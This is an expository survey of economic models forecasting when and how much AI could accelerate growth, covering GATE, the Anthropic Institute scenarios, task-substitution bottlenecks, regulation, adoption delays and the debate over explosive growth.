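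Recent AI models did poorly in a direct test of original research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training technique as good as one in a human-written paper they had never seen. The paper's technique lets a model learn from its earlier mistakes. The models could run experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempts achieved only 15% of the improvement reported in the paper. The experiment covered one technique in an early version of the test, so it doesn't show how AI would do across all research.

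Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether the software loop is already strong enough to sustain itself. They measure AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their calculation goes in three steps:

1. A 1% rise in research effort eventually raises software efficiency by about 1%.
2. A 1% rise in software efficiency raises the index by about 0.065 points.
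3. The loop therefore sustains itself if one more point on the index raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

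Even 9% is probably too high. Engineers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and their work is only one input into research, alongside computing power for experiments. But the calculation averages over a period in which AI became more useful for research, so the latest point may have added more than the first. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is getting stronger and could soon become self-sustaining. Their estimate leaves out hardware research and the money from higher output, both of which would lower the threshold.

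### From faster research to higher output

Even a self-sustaining acceleration in AI research might not raise GDP growth by much. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as improving algorithms whose results a computer can check, from the broad abilities that most paid work requires. AI could keep improving at the narrow abilities without improving as quickly at the broad ones. The models would then predict software progress correctly but overestimate output growth, because they assume that a more efficient AI worker is equally useful in all kinds of work.

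Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that AI will add more to the economy by doing ordinary work than by speeding up research. Davidson and colleagues' condition partly supports this. In it, automating 1% of production counts nearly twice as much as automating 1% of general research, because raising productivity across the whole economy takes so much research. Research on chips is the exception, but almost all the evidence from AI companies in 2026 is about software.

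Research takes time to produce ideas, and companies take time to build them into products and equipment, so faster research may add little to growth in the first few years. It plays only a small part in the Anthropic Institute's scenarios for the United States to 2030. Over the 24 years to 2050 it could matter far more, because better technology would also raise the output of every machine worker already built.

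## Simulations that give a date to the acceleration

To forecast when growth will rise, economists build simulations that calculate output for each year. Each simulation starts with the economy of a particular year and divides its output between consumption and various kinds of investment. That investment adds to the machines, chips and knowledge available the next year, and the calculation repeats.

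When growth rises depends on how much has to build up before AI can do more of the work, and how quickly it builds up. How high growth rises depends on how much work AI takes over each year, and how much the remaining work limits output. The timing and size of the rise are linked, because spreading the same automation over more years makes growth rise later and by less.

### From chips to output in GATE

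Epoch AI built the most detailed simulation of this kind for the whole world. Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025), in *GATE*, describe it. Its forerunner is a model that Tom Davidson published in 2023, in which the share of tasks AI can do depends on the computing power used to train it. GATE starts in 2025, with gross world product of $110 trillion and 3.6 billion workers, and repeats five steps each year:

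1. The world spends part of its output on AI chips, research into better chips, and research into better software.
2. The computing power of the chips, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, gives "effective" computing power.
3. Some of this trains AI systems, and the rest runs them.
4. More training lets AI do a larger share of tasks. More computing power for running AI adds "digital workers" to the tasks it can already do.
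5. People, digital workers and ordinary capital produce the year's output, part of which pays for the next round of investment.

Better software makes every existing chip more useful, but better chip designs help only when someone buys new chips. About 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year. In the studies behind the model, software improvements halve the computing power needed for a given result every 9 to 16 months.

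Step 4 largely determines the date. AI takes on no new tasks until its training passes a certain amount. After that, each tenfold increase in effective computing power adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do them all. Davidson called the distance between the amount of training where AI starts taking on new tasks and the amount where it can do them all the "FLOP gap", after the floating-point operations used to measure computing.

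Suppose full automation takes 10^36 operations and the gap is six tenfold steps, so automation starts at 10^30. If the number of operations used in training grows tenfold each year, then each year AI takes over a sixth of the work that remained at the start, and it finishes in six years. With a gap of three steps, automation starts three years later and takes three years, so it finishes on the same date but growth is much faster in the meantime. If full automation takes 10^38 operations instead, everything happens two years later at the same speed. The requirement for full automation therefore sets the date, and the gap has more effect on how high growth rises. Estimates of both the requirement and the gap are very uncertain.

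### A quarter of world output for AI

Training grows at a fixed rate in these examples, but in GATE it depends on investment. A single planner makes all the decisions, aiming to give the average household the best lifetime consumption. By default, the planner knows exactly how much computing power each task will take. With the default settings, gross world product grows by 23% in 2027. The model's population grows by 0.25% a year, so growth per person is only slightly lower. Cunningham puts the default growth rate at about 30% by 2035.

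Growth rises so early because the planner invests about $25 trillion in AI in 2025, roughly 24% of world output. Potlogea and Ho (2025) explain in *AI and explosive growth redux* that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would produce much of that value. Getting such AI even a year sooner can therefore justify an enormous investment.

Actual investment in 2025 was far lower. OpenAI's Stargate project, one of the largest plans at the time, was $500 billion, or 2% of the planner's figure for a single year. Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely, but they are not sure why actual investment is so much lower than in the model. Companies may expect to keep only a small part of the benefits. Investors may fear regulation or taxes, or doubt that AI can do physical work cheaply. The model may also be wrong in ways that investors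 can see.

Potlogea and Ho take the difference as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. Even if they are right, the date is unreliable, because a simulation that overestimates the first year's investment by trillions of dollars is little guide to growth two years later. With much less money for chips and research, effective computing power grows more slowly and automation comes later.

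Ege Erdil, the lead author, said in a remark that Cunningham quotes that he did not personally predict average US growth of 30% a year over the next ten years. He said the model could produce that result with some reasonable inputs, but he expected such growth to take longer, and the model itself might be wrong. Epoch AI calls GATE's results conditional forecasts and says they do not represent its own expectations.

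### How much the remaining tasks slow growth

Potlogea and Ho put more weight on the finding that growth can rise sharply long before AI can do everything. With the default settings, world output grows by more than 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. Growth reaches 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth, when AI has automated about 50 to 70% of tasks.

This is surprising because GATE includes bottlenecks. The elasticity of substitution between its tasks is about 0.6, so even if AI did unlimited amounts of 30% of the tasks, the other 70% would limit output. The table shows this limit in GATE's production function, as a multiple of output without automation, once ordinary capital has caught up.

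| Share of tasks automated | Default elasticity (0.6), workers change tasks | Default elasticity, workers cannot change tasks | Lowest elasticity allowed (0.17), workers change tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 70% | 21 | 6.4 | 4.2 |
| 90% | 350 | 35 | 16 |

By default, people whose tasks are taken over by AI move immediately to the remaining tasks. This eases the bottleneck in two ways, because AI does the automated tasks and more people do the others. Assuming that people move immediately is optimistic for a process that takes only a few years.

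Even the lowest ceilings allow a lot of growth if automation is quick. If AI's share of tasks rose from 30% to 40% in one year, with unlimited digital workers and no extra capital, output could rise that year by 29% at the default elasticity and by 13% at the lowest. If the same change took five years, output could grow by only about 5% a year at the default elasticity. So the figure of 20% growth at 30% automation applies to a world that spends a quarter of its output on AI, and a world that reached 30% slowly would grow much less.

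Potlogea and Ho tried to make the results less extreme with three changes. They made research less productive, to represent benefits that companies cannot capture. They also assumed that investors see a 50% chance that AI will never automate more than 30% of tasks, and they stopped workers from changing tasks. With all three changes, growth was 12% a year when AI had automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as the fastest East Asian economies of the twentieth century. Growth reached 30% a year only around full automation. Making research less productive barely changed the investment planned for 2025. Adding the investors' doubts lowered it from 24% to about 15% of world output, which is still far above actual spending.

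Adjustment costs delay the rise but don't cap it. A new chip factory takes roughly two years to build, and its specialised equipment is hard to produce quickly, so in GATE each chip costs more when the world adds many at once. An exponent sets how steeply the cost rises, and Erdil and colleagues consider values above 2. With an exponent of 3 and a one-year timescale, doubling the stock of chips within a year (before replacing old ones) raises the average price of a new chip to 2.3 times the normal price. Quadrupling the stock raises it to seven times the normal price. Better software avoids this cost because it needs no new chips.

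Adjustment costs for ordinary capital are milder. If the world spent as much on new capital in a year as all its existing capital was worth, about 27% of the money would be lost at the default setting. (Erdil and colleagues put the loss at around 70%, but that does not follow from their equation.)

GATE also overstates growth by assuming that digital workers need no robots, even for physical tasks, but understates it by assuming that technology outside AI never improves and that AI does no research outside chips and software. After full automation, the growth rate levels off, as it does in the simpler models where machines build machines. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, gives growth of 2 to 20 times the recent 3% a year during automation, or 6% to 60%, and advises against reading the results as precise predictions.

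### Three scenarios for the United States to 2030

GATE calculates when growth accelerates. Korinek and colleagues at the Anthropic Institute instead assume how much work AI does in 2030 and calculate the effect on the US economy. They start from estimates for mid-2026, when AI was relevant to about 14% of work and people used it for about a tenth of that, or 1.4% of all work. The table gives their assumptions for the start of 2030 and the results.

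| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of US work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| US GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32% higher |
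| US GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, US GDP grows by 2% a year in this model. The labour force grows by a third of a percent a year, so GDP growth per worker is slightly lower than the figures in the last row.

The first three assumptions go into the formula that Acemoglu used for his very low estimate. In the extreme scenario, multiplying labour's share of income (0.6), the share of all work done with AI (0.3) and the logarithm of the 123% gain (0.8) gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 14% (the exact result is 13.4%). The share of all work done with AI reaches 30% in less than four years, compared with 4.6% after ten years in Acemoglu's calculation.

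GDP rises much more than productivity because automated work needs machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI, though unemployment of nearly 12% offsets some of the gain in GDP.

The size of the GDP gain depends heavily on how much capital becomes available. Korinek and colleagues assume that a 1% rise in the rental price of capital increases its supply by 3%, which makes GDP in the extreme scenario 32% higher than without AI. If the supply rose by only 1%, GDP would be 21% higher. With unlimited capital at an unchanged price, it would be 43% higher.

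The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, a little lower than in GATE. When AI makes a task cheaper, demand for it rises, but not enough to keep the same number of people doing it. Published estimates of this elasticity range from below 1 to above 1. The elasticity has little effect on the productivity gain, which depends mainly on how much work AI does and how much it saves. The bottleneck would matter more in a simulation that continued until people did only a few tasks.

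The date and height of the acceleration both depend on how quickly AI spreads. Korinek and colleagues use S-shaped curves to connect the estimates for 2026 to their assumptions for 2030. In the extreme scenario, the share of all US work done with AI is about 7% at the start of 2028, 17% a year later and 30% at the start of 2030. Growth is so fast in the final year because the share rises by 13 percentage points. If the share reached 30% in 2034 instead, it would rise by about 6 points in the final year, and the boost to growth would be roughly half as large.

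If the curves continued past 2030, AI would take over another 12% of all work in the first year, 9% in the second and 5% in the third. The yearly gains shrink because the model's AI does only cognitive work, in occupations that employ 62% of American workers. Growth would probably fall back unless robots started to do physical work or the savings from AI kept rising quickly. Korinek and colleagues stop at 2030 largely because they do not model advances in robotics.

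### Why faster research adds so little by 2030

AI also increases research in this model, but only because the country spends a fixed share of its GDP on research. When AI raises GDP by 32%, research spending also rises by 32%. In the extreme scenario, the extra spending raises the annual growth rate of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02%. The stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Over several decades, the same increase in research would make the stock about 10% larger.

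Korinek and colleagues consider this a lower bound. In their model, new ideas do not make AI better at automating work. The assumed productivity gains include AI's improvements to its own successors, so the model cannot produce the self-reinforcing acceleration that Davidson and colleagues study. Even so, four years of faster research can add only a little to a stock of knowledge that took generations to build.

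The three scenarios are meant to compare assumptions and have no probabilities attached. Korinek and colleagues say that none can yet be ruled out. The difference between 2.4% and 15.4% growth comes from quantities that statisticians can measure over the next few years, such as the share of work people do with AI and the time it saves. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so growth figures for 2026 can't distinguish between them.

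Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026 about AI's abilities, use and effects, and put their answers into the model. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6% higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario, and the middle half of results ranged from 3% to 19%. Most people have little basis for estimating these inputs, but the range shows how much forecasts can differ even when they use the same equations.

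### AI as a tool or as a worker

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2025) examines how much growth from 2025 to 2045 depends on AI working independently. In the "Tool World" scenario, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but cannot replace them. In "Agent World", AI can do their jobs at least as well as they do, and developers can make as many copies as their computing power allows. Both scenarios are deliberate extremes, and Agent World assumes that developers have made such AI safe.

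Sytsma uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a value for each uncertain input at random from a plausible range, calculates growth, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution of outcomes shows how much uncertainty about the inputs affects the forecast, but not whether the equations are right. Its averages also depend on the ranges chosen.

Agent World's GDP grows an average of 3.8 percentage points a year faster. Since the two worlds have the same human population, this is also roughly the difference in growth per person. Tool World grows only about 0.2 points faster than the baseline, so nearly all the gain comes from AI that can replace people. Agent World grows by 4 to 6% a year on average.

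The median difference is 2.6 points, well below the mean of 3.8, because a few runs have extremely fast growth. Those runs raise the average level of GDP even more. An extra 3.8 points a year for 20 years would make Agent World's economy about twice as large as Tool World's, but in Sytsma's simulations it is on average three to four times as large, because in some runs Agent World's economy ends up several orders of magnitude larger. The median better describes a typical run and implies an economy about 1.7 times as large. Tool World grows faster in about 2% of runs, when AI agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

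The two inputs that best predict the difference in growth are the number of AI agents that a given amount of computing power can run and the share of output invested in computing. Together they largely determine when AI agents start to outnumber people in research. For example, if there were a million human researchers and the equivalent of 1,000 AI researchers, and the number of AI researchers doubled every year, they would make up half of all researchers after ten years and 90% after 13. If the same computing power could run ten times as many, they would reach 90% after about ten years. If their number doubled only every two years, they would reach 90% after 26 years, too late to appear in a simulation that ends in 2045.

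How fast growth gets depends mainly on how complete this change is. In runs where AI agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, annual growth by 2045 is at least 25 percentage points higher in Agent World than in Tool World. The gain is much smaller when the agents' share is lower. Research matters far more here than in the Anthropic Institute's model, partly because it has 20 years to raise productivity and partly because the number of researchers can grow much faster than GDP.

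An average lead of 3.8 points a year over 20 years could come entirely from a lead of about 15 points a year in the last five.

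## Bottlenecks and delays

AI that is very good at some tasks may add little to output if other tasks still need people. A hospital with instant, perfect readings of every scan would still need nurses, surgeons and beds. Economists call tasks that depend on each other in this way complements. They disagree about whether the tasks left to people would keep growth near 2% or only slow its rise. Construction, regulation and slow adoption could also spread AI's gains over more years.

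### What the remaining tasks do to output

Suppose output depends on many tasks with equal shares of total cost, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Output is then a harmonic mean:

1/*Y* = average of 1/*y* over all tasks

Here *y* is the amount of one task and *Y* is output, both as multiples of today's level. If half of all tasks yield 100 times more and the rest stay the same, 1/*Y* is 0.5/100 + 0.5 = 0.505, so output only doubles. If AI does unlimited amounts of 90% of tasks, output rises tenfold, or about 10% a year over 24 years. At 99%, output rises a hundredfold, or about 21% a year.

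This assumes that the people who did the automated tasks stop working. If they move to the remaining tasks instead, automating half of all tasks doubles the labour for each one left, and output nearly quadruples. When AI does 90% of tasks, each remaining task gets ten times as many workers, and output rises a hundredfold.

The table shows these multiples, with the yearly growth over 24 years in brackets. It also includes results for an elasticity of 0.3, the value *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses for the United States. Population is constant, so this is growth per person.

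| Share of tasks with unlimited AI | Elasticity 0.5, workers stop | Elasticity 0.5, workers move | Elasticity 0.3, workers stop | Elasticity 0.3, workers move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 (2.9%) | 4 (5.9%) | 1.3 (1.2%) | 2.7 (4.2%) |
| 90% | 10 (10%) | 100 (21%) | 2.7 (4.2%) | 27 (15%) |
| 99% | 100 (21%) | 10,000 (47%) | 7.2 (8.6%) | 720 (32%) |

Nobody has measured the elasticity between tasks directly. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on estimates for capital and labour, mostly between 0.45 and 0.87, and doubt that the value for tasks is below a third. But Jones and Tonetti point out that capital can replace labour both when customers switch between tasks and when companies automate more of them. An estimate for capital and labour includes both effects, so it is an upper bound for tasks alone. Jones and Tonetti also cite a survey of the evidence with an average of 0.3 even for capital and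 labour. A low value for tasks therefore seems more plausible than Erdil and Besiroglu allow.

### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that services such as live music get more expensive as the rest of the economy becomes more productive. A string quartet needs as many players as it did two centuries ago, but their wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere. As in the OECD's model, spending therefore shifts towards the work whose productivity grows least, and growth slows. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

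The worked example has the same result. When half of all tasks yield 100 times more and nobody changes jobs, those tasks fall from 50% of spending to about 1%, so improving them further adds little to output.

Computers have followed this pattern. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as one did in the 1970s, yet computers' share of US private business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. Charles Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), points out that people with 100 million times the computing power of the early 1970s are not 100 million times more productive.

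Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's idea to AI in a 2019 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. In their model, automation raises capital's share of income by giving machines more tasks, but also lowers it by making those tasks cheaper. The two effects can cancel out, so growth can stay steady and workers can keep a large share of income even when machines do nearly all tasks.

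*The Great Inflection?*, a June 2023 debate between Clancy and Besiroglu, discusses a simple example of bottlenecks in research. Every task is essential, and each takes 1% more work every year because ideas get harder to find. Machines take over 1% of the tasks each year, which frees 1% of researchers for the rest. The two changes offset each other, and growth stays at 2%. Growth can become explosive only if automation gets much faster or machines take over every task.

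### Weak links in past automation

Jones and Tonetti try to measure how much such bottlenecks, which they call weak links, have held back US growth. To find out which tasks machines had taken over, they asked ChatGPT to list each industry's essential tasks and estimate how far companies had automated each one in different years. By this measure, machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people still did.

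Total factor productivity in private business grew by 1.2% a year over the period. Jones and Tonetti find that almost none of this growth came from people getting better at particular tasks. Machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and using machines for more tasks raised productivity.

If companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving their existing machines, the US would have lost at least 87% of this productivity growth. The machines would have become extremely good at a third of the work, but the other two-thirds would have limited output.

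The 87% figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation were only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The elasticity matters less. If it were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss would still be at least 57%.

### Simulating AI with weak links

Jones and Tonetti then simulate US growth. In their model, the economy spends part of its output on research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks in both production and research. They run it first with machines improving at their past rate across private business, then with all machines improving as fast as those in the computer industry.

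| | Machines improve as in private business | Machines improve as in the computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of machines over people, per year | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth of US GDP per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Income compared with the old trend | 13% higher in 2060 | about 7 times as high in 2050 |

In the first case, AI adds about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth up to 2060. It makes no visible difference for 75 years whether machines can ever do the last few tasks. In the second case, growth averages about 9% a year from 2020 to 2050, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

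The dates in the fast case are probably too early even on its own assumptions, because US growth per person has been far below 4.2% a year since 2020. They are also sensitive to small revisions. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, slides from May, Charles Jones (2026) has growth in the fast case reaching 13% and income in 2050 at 23.5 times the old trend, compared with 7.4 times in the March paper. The slow case hardly changed.

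The speed of automation largely determines which case applies. In the March model, growth accelerates without limit if this sum is above 3%, the initial growth rate of total output:

0.5% + automation rate / (1 − elasticity)

The 0.5% is how fast people improve at their tasks. With an elasticity of 0.3, growth accelerates without limit only if the automation rate exceeds 1.75% a year. Jones and Tonetti measured 1.7% for the private business economy, which is just below that threshold, so its growth would eventually reach 19% a year, but only after a very long time. If the elasticity were 0.5 and the other values stayed the same, the threshold would be 1.25%, and growth would accelerate without limit.

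Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the disagreement about AI and growth to weak links. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), accepts the weak-link model but expects growth of at least 30% by 2040, because general-purpose robots could match typical workers by about 2030. After that, inputs such as energy would replace human labour as the weak links. The data behind the slow-growth case run from 1950 to 2023, so they contain little information about AI of this kind. But nearly all of the difference in growth depends on the blogger's date for robots, which is also a prediction.

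### Bottlenecks inside research

Faster research could remove bottlenecks in production, but research has bottlenecks of its own. A new drug, for example, needs laboratory work and trials as well as a good idea. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) models a laboratory with a fixed budget divided between people and machines, including AI. The laboratory's progress depends on the share of tasks that machines can do, how good they are at those tasks, and how easily strong results on one task can make up for weak results on another.

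A 1% improvement in the machines speeds up research by 1% times their share of research spending, or 0.2% if that share is 20%. Each further improvement helps less, because the machines' tasks become cheap and most of the spending goes to people.

The model also implies that, at an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely capable machines would speed up research by a factor of only 1/*s*², where *s* is people's share of spending. If that share is 80%, research becomes only 56% faster. If it is 10%, research becomes 100 times faster. An AI that can do more kinds of research work is therefore worth much more than one that gets better at the kinds it already does.

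This is a problem for models that measure research effort by the number of AI researchers. For example, the 13% threshold from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues assumes an elasticity of 1. With a lower elasticity, automating 13% of tasks would have a smaller effect. New ideas then face a second set of bottlenecks when companies try to use them in production.

### When automation is faster than the bottlenecks

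Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reply that the limit bottlenecks place on growth moves as AI takes over more tasks. Their model allows a growth singularity despite these bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough, according to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026).

In the worked example, where workers move to the remaining tasks and the elasticity is 0.5, the limit on output rises fourfold each time the share of tasks left to people halves. For the limit to rise by 30% a year, AI has to take over about 12% of the remaining tasks every year, or about 17% if the elasticity is 0.3. Both rates are far above the 1.7% that Jones and Tonetti measured for private business and the 4.2% they measured for computers.

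If AI took over 12% of the remaining tasks every year from 2026, people's share would fall from about 19% of all tasks to less than 1% by 2050, which is close to full automation. Output would rise at that rate only if the economy also built enough machines. The reply is mathematically correct, but it replaces the question of how fast output will grow with the question of how fast tasks will be automated.

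Strong bottlenecks can make growth slow for decades and then very fast, even if automation is steady. Suppose AI takes over one percentage point of all tasks each year, and displaced workers move to the tasks that remain. At an elasticity of 0.5, the limit on output rises by about 4% when people's share of tasks falls from 50% to 49%, and by about 23% when it falls from 10% to 9%. The limit quadruples when the share falls from 2% to 1%.

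### Building factories, power plants and robots

Even if AI could do every task, the economy would still need to build the machines. Construction time matters more at high growth rates, because the economy grows more while a plant is being built, so the plant is smaller relative to the economy when it opens.

The machine-building economy grows by 32.5% a year if it invests 25% of output, its machines pay for themselves in eight months, and each year's investment is ready the next year. If investment takes two years longer to be ready, growth falls to about 21%. A five-year delay lowers it to about 14%, and a ten-year delay to about 10%. Construction time therefore lowers peak growth considerably, but delays of a few years don't push the rise in growth past 2050.

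Erdil and Besiroglu found only a minor reduction in growth when they added investment delays to their model. They note that China has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached 15%, so explosive growth would need only twice the highest rate on record. China's record is weaker evidence that explosive growth is feasible than it seems, because China could buy machines and copy methods that other countries had already developed.

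The Earth's energy supply is unlikely to limit growth before 2050. By Erdil and Besiroglu's figures, the sunlight reaching the planet is about a thousand times the energy people use. If energy use grew in proportion to output, capturing a tenth of that sunlight would allow about 18 years of growth at 30%. Only about 1.5 million of 100 million square kilometres of habitable land is built up, which leaves room for about 16 years of such growth. These limits would lower or delay the peak only if explosive growth began by the early 2030s. But power plants and grids take years to build, so energy can still slow growth, as other construction can.

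Waiting for robots to do physical work could cause a much longer delay. Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if AI does unlimited amounts of the cognitive work that now accounts for a third of US GDP, and nothing else changes. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.3, GDP rises by less than a fifth. If the people who did that work moved to the remaining human tasks and doubled the labour there, GDP would rise by nearly half, which is less than 2% a year over 24 years. At an elasticity of 0.75, GDP would more than triple even if nobody moved.

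Without capable robots, explosive growth could easily come after 2050. Charles Jones uses self-driving cars to show how long change in the physical world can take. More than 20 years have passed since driverless cars completed a desert race organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in 2005. Better AI may make robots easier to develop than self-driving cars were, but a robot workforce also has to be cheap and numerous.

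### Regulation

Governments could limit the computing power that developers use to train AI, bar AI from work such as medicine or law, or restrict the data it learns from. The default version of *GATE* includes bottlenecks between tasks but no such rules.

A rule that reserves some tasks for people lowers the limit on output. If it covered 10% of tasks and workers moved to those tasks, output could still rise 100-fold at an elasticity of 0.5, or 27-fold at 0.3. The rule would lower peak growth, but an economy that approached the limit within ten years would still grow very fast during those years. Planning permission, clinical trials and safety approvals mostly delay growth.

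A worldwide limit on AI training could push the rise in growth past 2050. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that governments could maintain such a limit for decades, because any country that broke it could gain enormous wealth and military power. Besiroglu estimates that the cost of training a given AI system falls by about 60% a year. A system that costs $100 million to train would then cost about $10,000 ten years later, so over time more people could afford to break the limit.

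Their historical example is Britain's ban on exporting machinery and on the emigration of skilled workers, which smugglers evaded from the 1780s until the government gave up in the 1840s. The example shows how hard it is to keep a technology from spreading abroad, but it is weaker evidence about domestic rules, such as a requirement that a doctor sign every prescription, which governments routinely enforce.

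### Slow adoption

Companies often need decades to reorganise around a new technology. The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but the economist Thomas Philippon finds only one clear break in US productivity growth over the past 130 years, around 1930, after electrification. Charles Jones estimates that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT, much of its effect would come after 2050.

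Slow adoption lowers peak growth because it spreads the same gain over more years. A tenfold rise in output means average growth of 26% a year if it takes ten years, 10% if it takes 24 and under 5% if it takes 50. Slow spread between countries would lower world growth further.

Besiroglu expects AI to spread faster than electricity did. Earlier machines each did a small part of the work, and companies had to rebuild their factories around them. An AI that can do a whole job could replace a worker with fewer changes, and could help plan the changes that are still needed. This is a good reason to expect such AI to spread in less than 50 years. The argument applies less to AI that does only parts of jobs, which has to fit into existing work much as earlier machines did.

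### Nine arguments and their odds

Erdil and Besiroglu review nine arguments against explosive growth and estimate the chance that each would prevent it. They assume that AI can do most or all human work.

| Argument | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | Rules would have to hold worldwide for decades |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | Land and energy use could grow about a hundredfold |
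| Automation is slow | 10–33% | Even a slow transition would probably take no more than 30 to 40 years |
| AI is too unreliable or hard to control | 10–33% | People would probably keep too few tasks to block growth |
| Statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past revisions to GDP show no consistent bias |
| Research is harder than expected | 1–10% | More AI workers could be enough without new technology |
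| People prefer human-made goods and services | 1–10% | These make up too small a share of the economy |
| Earlier inventions did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None could replace workers in general |
| Physics sets a limit | 1–10% | The economy is still far from it |

Growth has become about 30 times faster since the first farming societies, and one new limit, slow population growth, appeared in that time. From this history, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another limit will appear before growth rises tenfold. Erdil and Besiroglu started with this estimate for scarce resources but lowered it because they could not find a resource that seemed scarce enough to limit growth.

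One paper considers a case in which people have to keep 25% of tasks, perhaps to supervise AI, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is a third. Output could still rise eightfold if workers moved to those tasks. For growth to reach 30% a year, the whole rise would have to happen in less than eight years, so keeping those tasks for people could hold growth below that rate if automation took longer.

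One study finds that counting free online content would have raised US growth by only about 0.03 percentage points a year from 1995 to 2014. This is some evidence against Kurzweil's claim that GDP misses most of the value of digital services.

If the nine obstacles were independent, the chance that none of them blocked explosive growth would be between 9% and 57%. But they are related, since AI that is very good at solving problems, for example, could help overcome several of them at once. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore put the chance of explosive growth this century at 33% to 66%, and they consider estimates below 20% unreasonable. These figures are judgments, and explosive growth this century could still come after 2050.

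Some of the replies also depend on a nearly unlimited supply of AI workers. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that all the world's computing hardware in 2023 could have run at most about 100 million simulated workers, a small fraction of the human workforce. A nearly unlimited supply would first require far more chips or much more efficient AI.

### Many small obstacles

Matt Clancy, an economist who studies innovation, puts the chance of explosive growth at 10–20% if AI can do most or all human tasks. Besiroglu puts it at 65%. In their debate, they define explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year per person, for at least a decade.

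Clancy doesn't expect any single obstacle to stop AI from greatly speeding up economic growth, but thinks that many small ones together could. Crops take time to grow, and diseases take time to progress in a trial. AI may have to learn some jobs as slowly as an apprentice does because nobody has written down how to do them. People have only so many hours a day for entertainment, and may want human teachers, performers and judges. Companies and political parties could also use AI mainly to compete with each other, for example in advertising or patent disputes, with little overall gain.

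Besiroglu replies that AI could shorten many of these delays. Engineers could launch dozens of different rockets at once instead of testing one design at a time, and simulations could replace some tests. Companies would also have more reason to remove a bottleneck as it became more expensive. Clancy answers that rising wages have encouraged companies to automate for more than a century, yet growth has not accelerated.

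The historical argument applies strongly to gradual automation but less strongly to AI that can do almost any job, since no earlier machine could. The obstacles Clancy lists make a lower peak in growth and a later rise more likely, but it is hard to estimate from them how much lower or later.

Samuel Hammond, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation in 2023, objects more to the growth models themselves. He first argues that each additional AI worker would eventually add less, as happens when a country has an almost unlimited supply of migrant labour. Growth models already include diminishing returns to research. Hammond goes further and expects the returns to fall towards zero without a major breakthrough, but he gives no measurement of how soon this would happen.

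Another argument is that fast growth in one industry doesn't mean fast growth everywhere. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits and make pizza more and more cheaply, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and better ways of making pizza may not help with those. This is a reasonable objection to models with a single kind of output, but it is weaker if the same AI can learn to make both foods.

Hammond also argues that production needs buyers, and that people have limited time to enjoy what they buy. A collector with hundreds of cars can drive only one at a time. Investment counts towards GDP, so measured output could grow quickly for some years while companies built machines. But they would have little reason to keep building unless they expected people to want the products.

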